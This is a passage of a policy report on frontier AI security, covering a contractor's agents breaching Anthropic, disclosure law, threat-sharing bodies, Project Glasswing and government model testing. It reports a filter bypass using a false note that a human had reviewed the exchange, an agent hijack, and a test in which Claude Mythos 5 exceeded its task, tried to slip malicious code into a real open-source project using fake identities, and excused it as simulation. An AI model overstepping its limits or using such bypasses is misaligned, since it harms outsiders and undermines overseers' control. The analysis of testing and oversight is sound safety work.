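Later that month Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said in its draft report that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

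The two companies disagree about how serious this was.

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it? | Under 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What does it show? | Flaws in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies | A limited set of systems was open, and Cathedral overstated the national security implications |
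| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It kept its access to data to the minimum | It broke some programme rules and did not disclose everything it had done |

Anthropic said the agents had reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that the company cut off access the same day.

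Both accounts of the timing could be true, if Cathedral counted from when it turned to the business software. Each company also has something to gain from its own version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells a product that customers must trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found significant problems. He saw outside software as a difficult risk for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

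His assessment seems fair. There is no evidence that the weights were in danger, but internal messages about unreleased models are valuable, and salary details could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe. The response was quick by ordinary standards. It would have been quick enough to stop a thief copying weights at 1 megabyte per second, but a thief copying at 100 megabytes per second could have finished before the end of the working day.

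### What the law requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It doesn't specify a level of security or which attackers the developer must be able to stop. It also doesn't mention training methods, which were apparently the target at OpenAI. "Unreleased weights" should include those of a public chatbot, since customers can use the model without receiving the weights, but the legislature could have made that clearer.

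The EU Code requires more. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also adopt the Code's listed measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures include keeping a register of the devices and places that hold the weights, checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and staging attacks to test the defences.

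Naming the attacker is the most useful of these duties because it gives an auditor something to test. A Californian developer can write that it uses "industry-leading safeguards", and nobody could prove it wrong. If it wrote that no single employee could copy the weights, a tester could try to copy them using one employee's account.

### Proving it without helping attackers

Developers have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, and SB 53 lets them redact such details. But an attacker gains very little from learning that a test took place and how it ended. A public summary might read:

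> Our controls are meant to stop criminal groups, or any single employee, from copying unreleased weights. We do not claim they would stop a state service that makes us a priority. In May 2027 an outside firm spent six weeks attacking the systems that hold the weights and the business software connected to our network. The firm could not copy out a decoy file, but it found 14 weaknesses, all of which we have fixed.

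This invented summary names no system, supplier or member of staff. The admission about state services would probably reveal little to a capable service, which would assume as much already, but customers and legislators are less likely to know it. If some weaknesses were still unrepaired, the company could tell the regulator at once and delay publishing the count until it had fixed the serious ones.

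The rest of the evidence could go to people who need it:

| Matter | Public | Regulator, in confidence | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company plans for | In full | The reasoning behind the choice | Checks that the defences match the claim |
| Limit on outgoing data | Whether one exists | The rate and the number of exits | Tries to copy out a decoy as large as the weights |
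| Access to weights | Rough number of people | Their roles and how the company vets them | Tries to act without a second approval |
| Outside software | Whether the test included it | Suppliers and what each can reach | Attacks through some of it |

The assessor can use a decoy file of random data to test every step of a theft without putting real weights at risk. The regulator doesn't need passwords or network diagrams, and holding them would create another security risk.

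Companies will also have to choose assessors whom others trust. The federal guidance encourages companies to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established security firms. Security firms know more about business software and stolen passwords, while METR and Redwood know more about what an AI agent might try, so a developer whose agents work inside its own network needs both. The contract should also let assessors attack through suppliers' software, because an assessor who examined only the computers holding the weights could have found no problems at Anthropic the day before Cathedral got in.

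## Sharing threat information and defensive work

Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic through software that other companies had written. No developer can repair all its suppliers' products by itself, and a developer that discovers a new kind of attack has information that its competitors, suppliers and the government could use. Public-private partnerships are supposed to get that information to whoever can act on it. Governments have relied on them to protect banks, power grids and telephone networks since the 1990s, so there is a good deal of research on how they fail.

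### What went wrong in earlier partnerships

*Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016) draws on British and American strategy documents and on interviews with officials, security firms and companies that run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. Both governments put partnership at the centre of their policy, but neither made clear what it involved.

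The two sides also wanted different things from it. Governments saw cybersecurity as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Companies saw it as a matter of money and reputation, and were willing to prevent an outage only if dealing with it would cost more. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and a $100 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. The measure is worth

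0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

to the developer, but $250 million to society as a whole. A company that considered only its own losses would turn it down.

Industry and government also disagreed about who should deal with attackers. According to testimony that Carr cites, industry thought government should deal with organised crime, terrorists and hostile states. American officials said that companies should take the lead in protecting their own networks. Carr calls the result "disputed responsibility". Each side could talk about partnership while expecting the other to handle the most dangerous attackers.

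Dunn-Cavelty and Suter (2009), in *Public–Private Partnerships are no silver bullet*, acknowledged the growing criticism of these partnerships but thought cooperation was inevitable. According to Carr, they wanted governments to coordinate networks of self-regulating companies instead of supervising companies closely. They also warned that handing the protection of citizens to companies is delicate because it is a core task of the state. Carr's main worry is accountability, since voters can remove a government that fails to protect them but can't remove a network of companies. This objection is strong wherever the likely attacker is a foreign state.

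This applies to AI as well. Anthropic openly excluded targeted nation-state programmes from its 2025 security claims, and none of the state laws on frontier models makes a public agency responsible for stopping them. Carr's interviewees also described commercial reasons for not sharing information that would apply to any AI developer. A company may prefer to fix a flaw before its competitors hear of it, and may fear that whatever it tells the government will reach them.

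Other parts of the criticism fit AI less well. Many water and power companies were once public services, so the state was passing on a responsibility, whereas private companies have built frontier AI from the start. A developer also has a strong reason to prevent theft, because the weights are its main product. Its interests differ from the public's mostly over what a thief might do with the stolen weights. Sharing information should also be easier among the few frontier developers, since Carr found that people shared most readily with colleagues they knew well.

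### The channels in use and under construction

| Channel | Members | What they share | Legal footing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Private agreement | Members report improved safeguards, without figures |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | Any willing AI company | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Act of 2015, due to expire on 11 December 2026 | The playbook gives a procedure, not results |
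| AI information-sharing centre | Still under discussion in February 2026 | Threats to AI security | Still under discussion in February 2026 | None by February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies and unnamed companies | Software flaws and repairs | Executive order; voluntary for companies | Began taking in flaws by July 2026 |
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Software flaws and methods of finding them | Anthropic's terms of access | Thousands of flaws found, far fewer fixed |
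| CVE programme | Anyone who finds a flaw | Public entries on known flaws | Voluntary | 442 entries in 2026 credited to Anthropic |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that every member firm had signed a voluntary agreement after about a year of working out its scope with their lawyers.

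The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members can report flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, including who is trying to break in and how; and "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help make a biological weapon. If one company finds a prompt that gets past its filters, the other five can try it on their own models and repair any that fail.

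The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had shared all three kinds and used them to improve their models' safety and security. It doesn't give the number of reports, how quickly they arrived or how many members contributed, so outsiders can't judge how active the exchange is. The Forum could publish those figures without revealing any jailbreaks.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, describes a voluntary process for sharing information with the government. A company reports an AI incident or vulnerability to the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which federal staff work with company security teams. The company marks how widely the information may be shared, from named recipients only to the general public. Agency staff can then analyse the report and warn others.

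The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" (technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address) with one another and with the government. The act protects companies from some lawsuits over this sharing and exempts it from federal antitrust law. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The act expires on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Clayton's task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks and energy companies to disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences, but adopted no new protection.

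Even if Congress renews the act, its definition of a threat indicator fits AI imperfectly. An intruder's address plainly qualifies. A jailbreak probably counts as a method of defeating a security control, though a cautious lawyer might hesitate. A test result showing that a model performs well on virology questions is hard to fit into the definition. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 calls for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing, which would be most useful for information that the act does not clearly cover.

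The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). ISACs are membership bodies in which companies from one industry exchange warnings. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the centre an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing ISACs. IT-ISAC would benefit from that choice, but its members already know one another, and Carr's interviews suggest that this matters a lot.

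President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The law firm Steptoe (2026) says its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which to repair first. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, though the White House cyber director did not name them. Companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

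Gold Eagle has a better chance than the AI-ISAC of producing something useful soon. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that partnerships built around a project generally did better than those built around a process, because they tended to have a clearer mission and a definite timeline. Gold Eagle's task of repairing specific flaws in a set order is a project, whereas the AI-ISAC is a standing centre for discussing AI threats, which can meet for years without anyone being able to say that it failed.

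### Project Glasswing found flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic began the largest trial of joint defensive work so far as a private project. By April 2026 its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to companies that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able", so each could decide how much to share.

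Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company expanded the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to write a fix, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days so that users can protect themselves before attackers learn about the flaw.

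The early results were impressive for finding flaws but poor for fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated serious in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

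By November the gap was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Together with the breakdown by Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, it gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total findings | 37,966 |
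| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixed flaws are 0.6 per cent of the total and 4 per cent of the valid ones in the ledger. The second figure is fairer to the maintainers, who can't fix a flaw before they hear of it, but it is still very low. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

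The ledger probably undercounts repairs. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, which is twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic also said in May that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The ledger tracks open-source projects, so it leaves out much of what companies fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more fixes than the entire ledger lists.

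Garrity is openly sceptical of the project, and VulnCheck is a security vendor. He points out that Anthropic's 442 entries are about 0.5 per cent of the year's CVE total and that attackers have exploited only two of them. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence against the project, because it could also mean that maintainers repaired the flaws in time. His evidence on duplicates is more worrying, because attackers can also find flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, which he attributes to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while the reports waited.

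Anthropic responded to the backlog by passing more of the checking to maintainers. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the company's OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to open-source projects that ask for them. Of 34 reports, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore rejected 76 per cent of the reports they had assessed, whereas Anthropic claimed that 94 per cent of its findings were real. Curl is a single project and may not be typical.

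If each report takes three hours to check, the 45 that Poireault says curl received would take 135 hours, more than three working weeks. A volunteer does this work, while Anthropic gets credit for finding flaws and the companies that build products on curl get safer software. This is another case of the disputed responsibility Carr describes, and the burden falls on the party least able to bear it. Anthropic and its partners could reduce that burden by sending a tested repair with each report, and by counting a flaw as a success only once users can install the fix. Paying maintainers would also help, and Anthropic's $4 million in donations was 4% of what it set aside for use of the model.

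### An attempted theft, and who answers for what

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service rents servers from a cloud company under a false name. It steals a contractor's password, logs in to a frontier developer's storage and starts copying a model's weights. An alarm goes off, and the developer cuts the connection after 5 per cent of the weights have been copied. Four days earlier, the service had used the same servers to probe a smaller developer, which didn't notice.

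| | Developer | Cloud provider | Sharing body | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Which account the intruder used and how much left the building | Who paid for the servers and what else they contacted | What its members have reported | Possibly, from intelligence, who is behind the servers |
| What it can do | Close the account, change passwords, check for other intrusions | Shut down the servers and preserve the records | Warn all its members | Investigate, bring charges, impose sanctions, warn other targets |
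| What it may lawfully share | Technical signs of the attack, with protection while the 2015 act lasts | The same signs, but customers' private data generally only with consent or a legal order | Whatever its members' agreement allows | Unclassified warnings; classified ones only to people with clearance |
| What it answers for | The security promises in its framework, and a report to the EU if the breach is serious and it signed the Code | Its contracts with customers | Its agreement with members | Protecting the country, with no deadline for warning a developer |

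Only the cloud provider can see that the servers contacted both developers, but it doesn't know that anyone tried to steal weights. The first developer knows about the theft but not about the attempt on the second. Officials may know who is responsible but be unable to tell either company. Carr found that even company staff with security clearance often couldn't use a classified warning, because acting on it would expose it. If a developer suddenly blocked the right ten addresses, the intelligence service would realise that someone had identified its servers.

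Even if every organisation in the table did its own job properly, the second developer might still not hear about the attempt, because none of them has a duty to warn it and the attempt would not meet California's reporting threshold.

A small but useful rule would require anyone who confirms an attempt to steal frontier weights to send its technical signs to one federal agency within 24 hours, without customers' names or an account of what went wrong. The agency would then have 24 hours to pass them to every frontier developer and large cloud provider, and to decide whether it could release anything from classified sources. If another developer later lost its weights, it would be clear who had been responsible for warning it.

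Choosing a lead agency is difficult. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (SC Media, 2026) notes that agreeing on a leader may be hard because Commerce and Treasury already have significant roles in AI policy. Treasury, the Department of War, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director also all have a part in Gold Eagle. This overlap is the best argument for the proposal, because a developer with an intruder in its network should not have to work out which agency to call.

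New bodies for sharing threat information could make this worse. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre to combine intelligence on AI threats. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes an industry alliance's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Either might be useful, but each adds a channel where a warning can go unaddressed while people elsewhere assume somebody has dealt with it.

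### Taking without giving

Voluntary sharing rewards companies that receive findings without contributing any. Suppose each of the Forum's six members finds ten useful jailbreaks a year. If the other five share theirs, a member receives 50 whether or not it shares its own. A member that withholds its ten also leaves its competitors' models vulnerable to them.

Members will probably notice who never contributes when there are six of them, but they might not when there are sixty. The Forum could make access depend on contributions, but if it simply counted reports, members would pad their totals with trivial ones. Glasswing's duplicates show how quickly a large count can become meaningless. It would be better to count reports that led another member to change a filter, a model or a security setting. The member that made the change can confirm it, and has little reason to exaggerate a rival's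 contribution.

### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products. Suppose a member of the Forum tells the others, "This prompt gets past our biology filter." They can now all fix that flaw. But a message that says "Our next model passes the virology test, so we are holding it until March" gives an important warning and also tells competitors when a product will come out. If they then delay their own models, a competition authority could suspect an agreement to restrict supply.

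The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. Those arrangements are most likely to work for jailbreaks and attackers' addresses, which have little commercial content. They will be hardest to apply to information about capabilities, because a safety warning can also reveal a company's business plans. An intermediary could remove launch dates and model names before passing a warning on. The developer could also give the full warning to the government, whose testers already see some models before release, and let officials decide what the other companies need to know. That is slower, but it avoids having six competitors decide among themselves which products to delay.

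### Companies outside the circle

The Forum's membership leaves out xAI, every Chinese developer and all the small ones. In February it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. There is a real security reason to go slowly. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking secret material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among six members is about 6 per cent. Among sixty it is

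1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45 per cent.

This justifies keeping a working jailbreak within a small group, but is a poor reason to withhold the defence. A member could send the exact prompt to the other five members and give everyone else a description of the weakness, a harmless test for it and a suggested fix. Small developers need that help more than Google does because they have fewer people looking for flaws.

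Some efforts to share threat information aim to reach smaller organisations. In September, OpenAI began a pilot with the centre that shares such information among state and local governments (Center for Internet Security, 2026). But the break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case for sharing more widely. Hugging Face was not one of the Forum's six members, so the Forum's agreement gave it no right to a warning when agents from one of those members broke into its systems.

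## Testing models under agreements with government

Under a testing agreement, government staff examine a model themselves, usually before its public release. Information-sharing bodies, by contrast, can pass on only what companies have already found. The United States has agreements with five developers through CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre called CAISI until autumn 2026. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their broader agreements with the British government.

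### From access to feedback

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the three newest American agreements, from May 2026, let government evaluators test a model before and after its release. They also let developers supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, which Edwards (2026) reports they frequently do in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

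Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Suppose a model with safeguards refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and completes three of the other five, but completes 60 when the safeguards are removed. The lower score shows roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and the higher score shows what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or defeating the filters. A company that published only the lower score would describe its product accurately but disclose very little about the danger if the weights were stolen.

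The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A good test question about nuclear weapons may itself be secret, because it reveals what a weapon designer needs to know. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

The developer then gets feedback meant to help it improve the product. This is straightforward when testers find a jailbreak, since they can hand over the prompt. A classified result is harder to use. If a company learns only that its model reveals too much about some part of weapon design, its engineers can't tell which answers to block. Testers could help by writing unclassified questions that expose the same weakness.

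The developer decides whether to release the model, and any improvements it makes are voluntary. Testers who find a serious fault before launch can ask the developer to wait, but it can refuse. If a developer promised in its safety framework to fix any serious fault the testers report before releasing the model, California could fine it for breaking that promise.

### What testers found in 2025

CAISI and the British institute tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the work led to security improvements at both companies, which each described publicly.

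OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

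Testers got past Anthropic's early safety filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response because blocking one disguise would have left others usable.

These are good results, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows why outside testers are useful even to a company with a large security staff. But both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to describe faults they had fixed. The accounts don't show whether the testers also reported faults that the companies didn't fix.

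### More testing, less publication

The American agreements began in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that the centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how thorough it was.

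An executive order of June 2026 created a separate review of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies write a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which models reach its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

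Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House finalised its framework for voluntary pre-release tests on 3 August but did not disclose the document, how it would measure models or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

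Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Foreign governments could learn from a published hacking benchmark which abilities worry American officials, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither problem would arise if the White House published the procedure, including who tests, how long they have and what happens when a model does worryingly well. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the strongest models is valuable, so officials could use it to reward companies they like.

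The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. This would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less to help a developer in a dispute with the military, because the Pentagon sponsors several of these centres.

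*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes how CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April and how the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. CAISSI does need more money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000, or about 4% of CAISSI's annual budget, on AI agents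 alone when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

### The July 2026 test in Britain

The British institute has more money and publishes much more, but in July 2026 it lost control of one of its tests. It was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must complete a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

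AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives figures from which the following table can be worked out:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them, so the rate from a fresh start may be lower.

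The institute accepts that its own choices contributed. It first allowed open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as they improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Errors in some task instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed, although it also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because testers had previously been unsure whether well-trained models needed one.

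Nobody was watching the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

A government tester has much the same duties as a developer. It must contain the agent, monitor it live, check that the task is possible and be ready to stop the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute is adding live monitoring that can block actions, and will require testers to justify internet access each time.

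The institute handled the aftermath well. It published its report a week after the discovery, told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an independent review by METR. The institute had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

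The American state laws, whose reporting duties fall on developers, required none of this. A testing agreement should fill that gap by setting out who watches the test, who warns victims and how soon, and who pays for any damage. Without such terms, the developer and the tester can blame each other, the developer pointing to the open connection and the tester to the model.

There is some truth in both complaints. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. By October the company was more critical of its own model and judged the behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

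The model might be excused if it thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

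The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a test. This is sound advice, because if testers dismissed every attack that came with such an explanation, a model could pass the test however badly it behaved.

### When the tester is also a customer and an adversary

Governments also buy AI models, and may disagree with developers about what government users can do with them. In 2026 the US government was testing Anthropic's models and buying them while also in conflict with the company.

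The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the military agreed to a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude unsafe.

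On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

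Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he called the company "hostile" and warned that it might disable Claude during military operations. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about new contract wording and said "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

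| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two judges to one |
| Was there a security risk? | No articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model | The department had "ample support" for finding a risk |
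| Was it constitutional? | No: it was retaliation for criticism, and Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes |

In the California ruling, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. Yet the government's record contains no discussion of why those tests would fail to reveal the hidden biases that Michael warned about in his memo.

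Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective in any developer's models. The department could have answered with this point, but it wouldn't have distinguished Claude from other models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was that officials didn't trust the company.

The appeals court gave that distrust much more weight. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the judges suggested at the May hearing that an unpredictable tool and a lack of trust in its supplier might be enough to justify the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's responsibility.

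*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon. It argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military that depends on a supplier can't be left unsure whether that supplier will try to control lawful operations. This is a strong reason to buy from someone else, which the California court agreed the department was free to do, but a weak reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur. On the facts, the California ruling is more convincing.

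Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

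### What the dispute means for testing

Michael based the case in his memo on Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the negotiations, and there is no sign that results from CAISI's tests played any part. But a company about to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off now has to consider what else the government might do with what it learns. Michael, who called Anthropic hostile, is also now designing the federal process for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic will have to decide how candid to be in that process.

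A conflict of roles can also make a tester too lenient, because an agency that finds a model's hacking abilities useful may be slow to recommend limiting them. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic was briefing agencies on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA began using it. Under the June order, the NSA's director also decides which models' hacking abilities call for government review.

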